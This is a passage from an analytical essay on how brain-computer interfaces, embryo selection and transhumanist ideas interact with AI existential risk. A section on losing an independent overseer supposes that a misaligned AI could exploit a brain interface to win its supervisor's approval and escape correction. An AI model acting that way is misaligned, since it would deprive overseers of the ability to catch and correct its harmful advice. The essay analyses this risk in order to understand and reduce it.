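Past dictatorships could not reliably learn what people thought but did not say. Jack Rafferty argued in *A New X-Risk Factor* (2020) that brain-computer interfaces might remove this limit. A regime that could detect disloyalty before anyone acted on it, and perhaps stimulate loyalty directly, might never face a successful revolt. Such a regime ruling the whole world would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

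Secret police would need AI to monitor brain recordings on any large scale. They could not employ enough people to study the recordings of millions, but software could process them continuously and find patterns that human analysts would miss. Neither brain recording nor AI could do this alone, so the danger involves a strong interaction between them.

Today's decoders are much more limited. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes Brain2Qwerty, an AI system that accurately guessed what people were typing from signals recorded by sensors outside the head. Despite the title, the system only worked out text that the participants were already typing, and they were not hiding anything. Detecting a concealed opinion in someone who refuses to cooperate is a different task, and the opinion might not correspond to any signal that is consistent across people.

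Accuracy might matter less to a dictatorship than to a court. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning resistance, and a detector identifies 99% of them while wrongly accusing 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 real opponents and 999,900 innocent people, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be correct. A regime willing to detain a million people could still use such a detector, though a democracy could not. Fear of the detector might also discourage resistance, even if the detector hardly worked.

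Phones already reveal where people go, whom they meet and what they read, and people tell chatbots private thoughts that they would once have told nobody. AI can search all of this for signs of dissent. In principle, brain monitoring would add a great deal, because it would reveal opinions that people never express. But a government able to force implants or sensor caps on an entire population would already have extraordinary control over it, so brain monitoring would do more to keep such a regime in power than to bring it to power. More plausibly, people would choose to wear sensors for work or entertainment, and a later government would seize the data. Some legislatures have begun to protect neural data, but these laws offer little protection against a regime that can repeal them.

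### Losing an overseer who is independent of the AI

People can correct an AI system only if they notice when it is wrong, and they are most likely to notice if their mistakes are unrelated to its own. Suppose that an AI system gives harmful advice in 10% of important cases and an independent human overseer misses 20% of those. Harmful advice then goes unnoticed in 2% of important cases. If the overseer relies on the same system to recall facts, direct attention and weigh options, and therefore misses 80% of the harmful cases, the figure rises to 8%. In the worst case, the overseer agrees with everything and the figure is 10%, the same as with no overseer.

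An interface could bring this about without malice. A useful one would learn which information its user wants and supply it before the user asks. If it left something out, the user would not notice. A misaligned system that benefited from the overseer's approval could produce the same effect more directly, especially if it could also stimulate the brain.

Reliance on chatbots has already started to cause the same problem, since an official who asks an AI system whether the system's own plan is safe is not getting an independent check. But that official can still close the program and ask a colleague who has never used it. Someone whose memory and attention depend on a brain connection to the system might be unable or unwilling to think about the question without it. The two cases differ only in degree until switching off the device leaves the user unable to judge the system.

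This hazard bears most directly on existential risk because it weakens a protection against AI itself. An implant that supplied wrong information might hardly matter without advanced AI, since it would cause ordinary mistakes, but with advanced AI it could leave no one able to object. The interaction between enhancement and AI could therefore be large even if only a few hundred people were affected, provided they were the people supervising the most powerful systems.

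It also exposes a conflict within the case for merging. Musk and Altman want a close connection so that people are not left behind, but a closer connection makes it harder to check the AI from outside. Ownership could make the conflict worse. OpenAI is the largest investor in Merge Labs and has agreed to supply AI models for its research, so it might one day both build an AI system and help finance the interface through which people judge that system. AI developers could avoid much of the danger by choosing overseers who have no interface, or whose interface runs on a separately built system. Oversight would then be slower, which is the problem supporters of merging want to solve.

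## The view that transhumanism itself adds to the danger

Critics of transhumanism think the wish to go beyond human limits is itself part of what makes AI dangerous, whereas Musk and Altman present merging with AI as a protection against it. The critics make three independent arguments. Some argue that enhancement would divide people into rulers and ruled. Others argue that hopes of a posthuman future drive companies to build superintelligence, or that the promise of a vastly longer life tempts people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

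### Equal rights and a shared human nature

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea, if people embraced it, would most threaten the welfare of humanity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, and Bostrom published a reply the same year, *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, expects transhumanism to damage equality first. The American Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, but in 1776 this did not include women or black people. Later generations slowly accepted that being human is enough to entitle a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this rests on a belief in a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, so he asks what rights enhanced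 people would claim and what rights everyone else would keep. He expects people to accept enhancement in small, reasonable-looking steps without noticing the moral harm.

Fukuyama's argument is weak against cognitive enhancement. If the human essence outweighs differences in intelligence, a gain of 30 or even 50 IQ points should not affect anyone's rights, because gaps of that size already exist between people with equal rights. His worry makes more sense as a prediction about politics. People have often denied rights to groups they wrongly believed to be inferior, and real, measurable differences would make such treatment easier to defend.

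One transhumanist answer is to base rights on something other than being human. James Hughes, who wrote the transhumanist book *Citizen Cyborg*, uses the term "human racism" for the belief that people have equal moral status merely because they are human. According to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006), a hostile account of one of his talks, he would reserve full rights for self-aware beings. This would protect enhanced people and perhaps a self-aware AI. But it could exclude some humans, such as newborns, and might encourage people to rank one another by mental capacity, which is what Fukuyama fears.

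Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits depend on each other. He says that people who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If he is right, a treatment that made people gentler might have harmful effects that nobody could predict, which counts against confident plans for moral enhancement. However, he gives no evidence that the traits are inseparable, and uncertainty about side effects is as much a reason for careful trials as for avoiding the treatment.

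### Unequal access to enhancement and AI

Thomas thinks the danger comes from the economy. He says transhumanists discuss enhancement too abstractly, as if it did not matter who develops the technology and who profits from it. In his view, advanced capitalism treats people as instruments, and transhumanism does the same when it approaches life as an engineering problem and ranks people's capacities by what is easy to measure. He therefore judges the movement by its own leaders' professed values of inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge. He argues that, under present conditions, "data totalitarianism" would defeat the aim of questioning, "transcendent conformity" that of plurality, and "systemic dehumanization" that of inclusivity.

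Many transhumanists answer that each person should be free to modify their body or to refuse. Thomas replies that this makes individuals responsible for whatever goes wrong. The freedom to refuse may also mean little, since Fukuyama asks whether anyone can risk not following once some people have moved ahead. But Thomas's argument depends on who can get enhancements. A public health service could offer one to everyone, and even a private company often earns more from a mass market than from a few rich customers.

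If a small group kept both enhancement and AI to itself, the two advantages might multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that an elite makes up 1% of the population, enhancement makes each member five times as productive, and AI makes each member 30 times as productive.

| What only the elite has | Output of each member | Elite's share of all output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technology | 1 | 1% |
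| Enhancement | 5 | 4.8% |
| AI | 30 | 23% |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 150 | 60% |
| Both, if AI makes human skill irrelevant | 30 | 23% |

If the gains multiply, the interaction is about 33 percentage points, and 1% of people produce more than everyone else combined. If AI makes human skill irrelevant, the interaction is about −4 points, and enhancement adds nothing to AI's effect. The outcome also depends heavily on who has AI. If everyone had AI and only enhancement were exclusive, the elite's share would fall back to 4.8%.

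Power depends on more than output. If AI ended rulers' dependence on workers and taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, enhancement could make membership of the elite hereditary. Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of a "biological caste system", in which a genetic elite rules an unenhanced class, in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk. Such a system could be an existential catastrophe if the lower class could never escape it. AI would contribute most to establishing this kind of rule, and enhancement would help rulers justify it and pass it on to their children.

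The natural reply is Benson-Tilsen's argument for wide access, that enhancing everyone would also strengthen the majority that has to restrain a dangerous few. Hughes belongs to a wing of transhumanism that wants to share the benefits broadly for similar reasons. In the example, equal access to both technologies returns the elite's share to 1%. But everyone would need access of equal quality at roughly the same time. A company could sell the public a weaker AI system than it uses itself, and a subsidy for embryo selection would not enhance people already born.

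Cremer and Kemp give another reason to keep power widely spread. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. If this holds for government, an enhanced elite with similar backgrounds and beliefs would make mistakes that a broader public would catch. It may not hold when the gap in ability is very large, or when most people cannot understand the question.

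### Ideology as a reason to build superintelligence

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the group and describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of it. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

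Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, roughly what other writers call advanced AI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the research institute Gebru founded, traces the bundle's values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain widespread in the movement to build such AI. It also says that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps their makers escape accountability. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's remedy as building systems with a well-defined scope.

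The causal claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe the AI industry without these beliefs. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit but insists that the ideology is "no less integral". The ideology probably mattered most in the early years, when there were no general AI products to sell and backers needed another reason to fund the work. Now that AI brings in revenue, companies would have a strong reason to continue even if every transhumanist left, and so would governments that fear falling behind militarily.

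The beliefs also lead people to opposite policies. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, while many effective altruists fear that it will kill everyone. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres says that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two camps would stand about an inch apart, because they want nearly the same future. Bostrom's observation that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, supports Torres's claim. But the camps choose opposite policies because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that disagreement matters more for estimating the risk than the similarity of the futures they want.

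Many of the first warnings also came from transhumanists, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Cremer and Kemp, who are hostile to the techno-utopian outlook, credit it with an important role in establishing the study of human extinction. They also report that by late 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder shares much of that outlook, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. The warnings may still have backfired in part, because ambitious people who hear that a machine could transform the world may conclude that it is worth building. The ideology seems to have encouraged both the race and the opposition to it.

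The field's links to eugenics, like its transhumanist origins, do not settle whether the arguments about AI are true, but they are a reason to check whose lives those arguments treat as valuable. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* adds that Torres's real objection may be to analytic moral philosophy, where repugnant thought experiments are common. Philosophers of many schools ask, for example, whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes both the pessimists and the accelerationists as sincere, which counts against the charge that talk of safety is a cover. A company could still use sincere researchers' language to deflect criticism.

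In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) applies the thesis to Altman. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's older statements. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that in the most extreme version of the merge people would upload their brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. He also signed up with Nectome, a company offering to preserve his brain for uploading after his death. Torres argues that uploaded minds would be a new species of "digital posthumans", which would have no bodies and could share memories directly. A plan that "saves" humanity by uploading people might leave no biological humans.

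Torres also asks who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers, and is sure that technology billionaires would exclude almost everyone. Torres's evidence is that some of them already live in gated communities and have private bunkers. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI has sold its existing products to as many people as it can. Ownership is more troubling, because even if everyone were allowed to merge, whoever owned the hardware could pause, copy or alter the people running on it. These people would depend on the owner more completely than any employee depends on an employer, or any citizen on a state, today.

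### The promise of a longer life

Hope for enhancement can raise the risk from AI before anyone is enhanced, because it gives people a reason to build it quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies that reason. He argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, because everyone now alive will die anyway without a medical breakthrough. Superintelligence might cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

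His simplest model counts the years that people now alive can expect. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If medicine held everyone's death rate at that level, remaining life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone and otherwise produces these long lives. Launching increases life expectancy if

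(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Someone who cared only about expected years would therefore accept almost a 97% chance of death. The figure is this high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A person who expects better medicine but no radical life extension thus has much less reason to take the risk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as accepting "a non-zero chance" that superintelligence kills the species, which understates how high a risk this calculation allows.

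Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, because they value later years less than the next few. He adopts a measure of this attitude from health economics, but applying it to the simple sum lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%.

### Launching now or waiting

The sum assumes that people must launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom's next model lets them wait while researchers make it safer. Until launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch the rate is m₁ = 1/1,400. Meanwhile safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe at a constant rate r. One more year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal loss gives the level of risk at which to launch:

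P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research reduces the risk by 10% each year, r is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. At that point another year would cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, and ordinary deaths would cancel the gain. When the starting risk is already below P, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
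|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, unless the danger is extreme, and it need not last long when progress is fast. But even with steady improvement of 10% a year, the model's best choice is still to launch at a risk of nearly one in five.

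Adding more realistic detail, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). The label fits the first stage better than the second, when Bostrom wants developers to slow down. However, his plan requires competing companies to show restraint in the second stage, which they have not done so far.

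The model also contains an argument for enhancement. If anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, people would have time to wait for the risk to fall. Suppose the treatments raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400. With risk falling by 10% a year, people should then launch superintelligence when the risk reaches 1.7% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that means waiting 32 years instead of 9. Life extension would make a world with advanced AI safer by removing the reason for haste, which is a negative interaction effect. Bostrom agrees that such treatments could justify a much longer delay, although the difference is modest when he discounts future years at 3% a year. He does not estimate how likely the treatments are to come first.

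### What the calculation omits

Bostrom acknowledges that the models count only people alive now, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Including future generations can greatly reduce the break-even risk in the first sum. Today's 8 billion people have about 320 billion years left in total, or 11,200 billion with long lives. Suppose that 100 billion more people would live for 70 years each if humanity survived, and that superintelligence would not change their number or lifespan. They add 7,000 billion years to both sides, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 60%. With 10 trillion future people, it falls to 1.5%. If superintelligence also gave future people better or longer lives, the acceptable risk would rise again, but they would still have little to lose from a delay that made the launch safer.

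A heart patient can consent to or refuse an operation on their own body, but the developers of superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who refused. People also differ in how long they can afford to wait. In the waiting model, with risk falling by 10% a year, a person with 8 years left should want to launch at a risk of 54%, while a child with 75 years left should want to wait until it falls to 11%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor, which favours an earlier launch. That is a defensible view about whom to help first, but it does not justify making the child accept the larger risk.

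Adding up life-years also ignores how they are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of doom can be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would be worthwhile under the first calculation, because giving the other four 1,400 years each produces an average of 56 years per person, more than the present 40. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, and a 96% chance of killing everyone isn't obviously better.

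Bostrom does not present the paper as a complete ethical case. The forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, and a reply in the LessWrong discussion describes concern for existing people as one component of a more plausible view. Still, the calculation shows that the risk from AI depends partly on what people hope to gain, because someone who believes they could live 1,400 years can rationally accept a danger that would seem reckless to someone who doesn't.

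### Harm caused by the response

Cremer and Kemp warn that attempts to prevent a catastrophe can themselves do great damage, which they call "response risk". They mainly criticise the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of transhumanism, a duty to maximise total welfare, and overwhelming concern for the far future. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt in technology is an existential catastrophe, so people who hold this view seem to have to choose between developing dangerous technologies and failing by never developing them. Cremer and Kemp think this rules out bans and moratoriums too quickly. They point out that a 1970s treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on the technology.

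Fear of extinction can also justify extreme political measures. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It gave the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons because of the threat those weapons created. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation may not apply to AI, but it undermines the assumption that stronger powers always make people safer. A government could use the fear of enhanced terrorists or superintelligent machines to establish surveillance that outlasts the danger.

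The critics' remedies also carry response risk. Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could backfire, including secret projects, a military exemption and enforcement that becomes totalitarian. A worldwide ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would need inspectors with real power. Cremer and Kemp prefer bans to surveillance, but enforcing a ban may require some surveillance.

They would leave such choices to democratic assemblies in which ordinary citizens deliberate before they vote. They argue that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to cause wars, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that could kill a large share of them. This is a reasonable safeguard against an elite that would sacrifice living people for a distant utopia, but it is less reliable against the promise of a longer life, because the voters themselves would benefit. An ageing electorate might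 choose to hurry, and people who are not yet born could not vote against it.

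## Will advanced AI arrive before enhancement matters?

The simplest objection to the idea of a combined risk is that enhanced people won't exist in time to influence what happens with AI, though most arguments for and against enhancement assume they will. If AI systems outperform every human researcher, official and soldier before enhancement has changed anyone very much, a world with both technologies will be about as dangerous as a world with AI alone, with almost no added risk from their interaction. Judging this objection requires estimating when enhancement could produce people able enough to make a difference and when advanced AI will arrive.

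### What drugs do for healthy adults

Drugs are the fastest form of enhancement, because an adult can take one today. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit disorder and modafinil for sleep disorders, and some healthy people take them to help them study or work. In trials, healthy volunteers have generally shown small improvements on some tests of memory and attention and none on others.

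The evidence is less encouraging for harder tasks. In *Not So Smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested 40 healthy adults on "knapsack" problems, which involve finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each volunteer took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on separate occasions. The drugs made people work longer and try more combinations, but the quality of their choices fell, and they did no better than with the placebo. Even a drug that raised general intelligence by a fifth of a standard deviation would add only 3 IQ points, and the gain would last only until the drug wore off.

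### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Embryo selection has a lasting effect, and a short formula gives its expected size. A laboratory gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Each variant's weight reflects how strongly it went with the trait in an earlier study of many people. Let r² be the share of IQ variance that the score predicts in the general population. About half of the relevant genetic variation lies between families, and a couple can choose only within the other half, so the useful share is r²/2. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a couple has n embryos, the one with the highest score should exceed their average embryo by

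gain ≈ E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2).

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 5% of the variance, the gain is

1.54 × 15 × √0.025 ≈ 3.65 points.

The gain from selecting embryos grows with the square root of the variance a score predicts, so the score must predict four times as much variance to double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less, since going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

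*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by 11.5 points. That gain would require a genetic score that explained half the variance in IQ, which is essentially all the heritable variation they assumed. No score came close to that in 2014. Their forecast of timing was more accurate. They expected modest selection to become feasible in five to ten years, and the first baby selected for several traits was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online cost-benefit analysis.

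Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryo selection using an existing genetic score that predicted 4.3% of the variance in IQ. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive abilities other researchers had measured, randomly paired them on a computer, and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and the best of five, a typical number for one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), gained about 2.5.

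An average gain does not guarantee a gain for any one family. Karavani and colleagues also examined 28 large families with adult children, treating the siblings in each family as if they had been embryos in one batch. Their genetic score for height predicted about 24% of the variance, far more than their score for IQ did. Even so, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the family average. For IQ, they considered a hypothetical case in which average parents chose among ten embryos using a score that predicted 15% of the variance. The chosen child's expected IQ was about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and a one-in-four chance of falling below 100.

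### What the companies claim

Companies now promise larger gains. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that in 2025 the American company Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That comparison overstates the benefit, because parents who did not select would get an average embryo rather than the worst. By Nucleus's own figures, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

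Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. The formula correctly converts this to a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos, but the 19% is disputed. Nucleus tested its score on a short verbal and numerical test, then adjusted the result for the test's unreliability. If 60% of the variation in test results reflects real ability and the rest is noise, the score would predict only about 11% of the variation in the results themselves, and the gain on that test would be 5.5 points. The adjustment is reasonable, because parents care about ability rather than performance on one short test. But it means that part of the improvement since 2019 comes from a change in what people are measuring.

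*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, calculates that selecting from ten embryos would gain at most about 6 IQ points, even with the best score this kind of genetic study could yield. The noise adjustment could explain much of the difference between that limit and Nucleus's 7 points. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* gives a more sceptical estimate of perhaps a few IQ points and describes the predictions as extremely uncertain.

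In September 2026, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus, an embryo-testing start-up, stop implying it can tell which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, Freedom Bunker reports. The main American society of fertility doctors had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use such screening at all. Nucleus still offered predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

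The table applies the formula to these different assumptions, rounding each gain to the nearest IQ point.

| What the score captures | r² | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as published scores in 2019 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Nucleus's 2026 claim | 0.19 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| All common genetic variants | 0.33 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.50 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 24 |

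No figure in the table reaches 30 points, the lower end of strong intelligence amplification. Even if the heritability of IQ were 80% and a score captured all of it, a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to gain 30 points.

### Losses between the laboratory and the child

Real gains are smaller than the formula predicts, because the best embryo often doesn't become a child. According to Karavani and colleagues, 35% of embryos from women aged 35 have the wrong number of chromosomes, rising to 60% at age 40. Others are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients and the best score available in 2016. A predicted gain of about 3 points for ten embryos fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Younger couples without fertility problems would probably lose less, but they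 would have to go through IVF just for the screening.

Parents also want more than intelligence. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. Selection for IQ may also bring unwanted changes, since some variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia. Scores built mostly from people of European ancestry are less accurate for everybody else.

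Few children have come from this process so far. In May 2026 the companies said they had helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies, and the service cost as much as $50,000 on top of the IVF (NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026)). Suppose there are 500 such children, their parents are of average intelligence, and each child gains 5 points. Selection would then raise the expected number with an IQ above 145 from about 0.7 to 1.9. The industry would have added roughly one person to the millions already above that level, which is far too few to affect AI research in either direction.

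### Stronger methods

A large rise in intelligence would require methods that nobody can yet offer. One such method would turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and then into hundreds of eggs, so that a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that this might add 15 to 30 IQ points in practice. According to the table, the upper half of that range would require much better genetic scores than today's.

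Iterated embryo selection goes further by repeating the selection over several generations before anyone is born. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, five rounds with ten embryos each would add about 35 points if the gains did not shrink. They probably would shrink, because each round uses up some of the variation, and scores may become unreliable far outside the range in which researchers tested them. The main technical obstacle, according to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that the human version may be decades away.

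Germline editing could in principle add variants that neither parent carries, but intelligence is a poor target for it because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. Editing also has to change the variants that cause the effect, and a polygenic score may only identify variants near them. If each correct edit added 0.3 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 100 edits. Current methods cannot safely make more than a few different edits in one embryo, and every edit risks damaging the cell.

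In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. In late 2025 the American start-up Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Another American company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar plans. Both say they aim to prevent inherited disease, and neither had begun a pregnancy with an edited embryo when it announced its plans.

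### A researcher in 2050

A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2027 will turn 22 around 2050. Very gifted people sometimes start research earlier (John von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20), but this moves the date by only a few years. A method that first reached clinics in 2040 would produce young researchers in the early 2060s.

Forecasts for AI vary widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In late July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a set of mostly academic tests. It was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also pass a demanding two-hour conversation test and direct a robot in assembling a model car. If the second forecast is right, the child selected in 2027 will be about four when such a system appears.

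Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, a forecasting group, track the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continued for two years, the length would grow from one day, for example, to between 40 and 64 days. This trend does not itself give a date for advanced AI, and it might slow down. But it would have to slow down a great deal for AI research to still be limited by the supply of human talent in 2050.

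The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates. Its definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that such a system will exist by 2050.

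The institute's figures give enhanced children a reasonable chance of growing up first. However, enhanced researchers would lose their importance once AI surpassed them at AI research and alignment, which could happen years before it surpassed professionals in every occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus's definition sets too low a bar, since a system could pass its tests and still be a poor scientist.

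### What could give enhancement more time

Uncertainty about these dates is the best reason not to dismiss enhancement, which could matter even if it probably arrives too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives in the 2050s, and that a large group of strongly enhanced researchers would in that case reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Having such a group by 2050 instead of 2060 would lower the total risk by 0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point. If enhanced people would instead make AI more dangerous, as some of Benson-Tilsen's counterarguments suggest, their earlier arrival would raise the risk by a similar amount.

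The slowness of enhancement would matter less under the pause in AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But if the pause began in 2027, it would have to last more than 20 years for children selected as embryos that year to grow up and start work. Since present methods add only a few IQ points, governments would also have to wait for stronger methods and then for another generation to grow up.

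Benson-Tilsen argues that exceptional people would weaken the motive for building AI. This might happen even before any enhanced child grew up, if the public expected enhanced people to make the discoveries that AI developers promise. But patients are unlikely to accept a promise of cures in 2055 as a substitute for cures in 2032.

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The drugs tested so far have small effects, and the brain implants now in trials restore lost abilities without giving healthy people new ones. Scientists might one day edit genes in an adult's brain, but they would have to deliver many edits to billions of cells. Some of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect while the brain is growing, so the same edits might do less for an adult than for an embryo. An effective adult method could enhance people who already run AI laboratories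 and begin to affect risk within months. The timing objection is therefore much stronger against embryo selection than against adult enhancement, although there is little evidence that a powerful adult method is close.

### AI as an accelerator of enhancement research

AI might also shorten the wait for enhancement by doing some of the research. That would make a world with both technologies more likely, however they interact in it. The calculation of interaction effects leaves out this link.

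Better prediction is the most immediate possibility. Karavani and colleagues noted in 2019 that improved statistical methods might explain up to 40% of the variance in height from existing data, compared with about 24% for the score they used. Those methods are a form of machine learning, but much simpler than what people now call AI. They are also approaching a limit in predicting intelligence. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If that is true, perfect analysis of common variants would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos only from about 7 IQ points to 9. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* derives the same limit by a different method.

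Measuring the effects of rare variants might improve scores further, but researchers would need many more genomes to do it. For height, Karavani and colleagues estimate that this would take complete genome sequences of 10 million to 100 million people. AI can analyse the genomes faster, but somebody still has to recruit the volunteers and test their abilities.

AI has had more striking results in cell biology. In August 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported using a specialised language model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. In laboratory tests, the new versions raised some markers of this change more than fiftyfold. This change is the first step in making eggs from skin, but scientists could already do it. The main obstacle is turning human stem cells into working eggs. The results also came from the companies that developed the method.

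AI has also produced a gene editor that works in human cells, which the American company Profluent designed using a language model trained on natural proteins. AI can therefore invent useful biological tools, but researchers would still need to know which of thousands of genetic variants to change. Neither the editor nor the stem-cell result shows how many years AI has cut from the time needed to produce an enhanced person.

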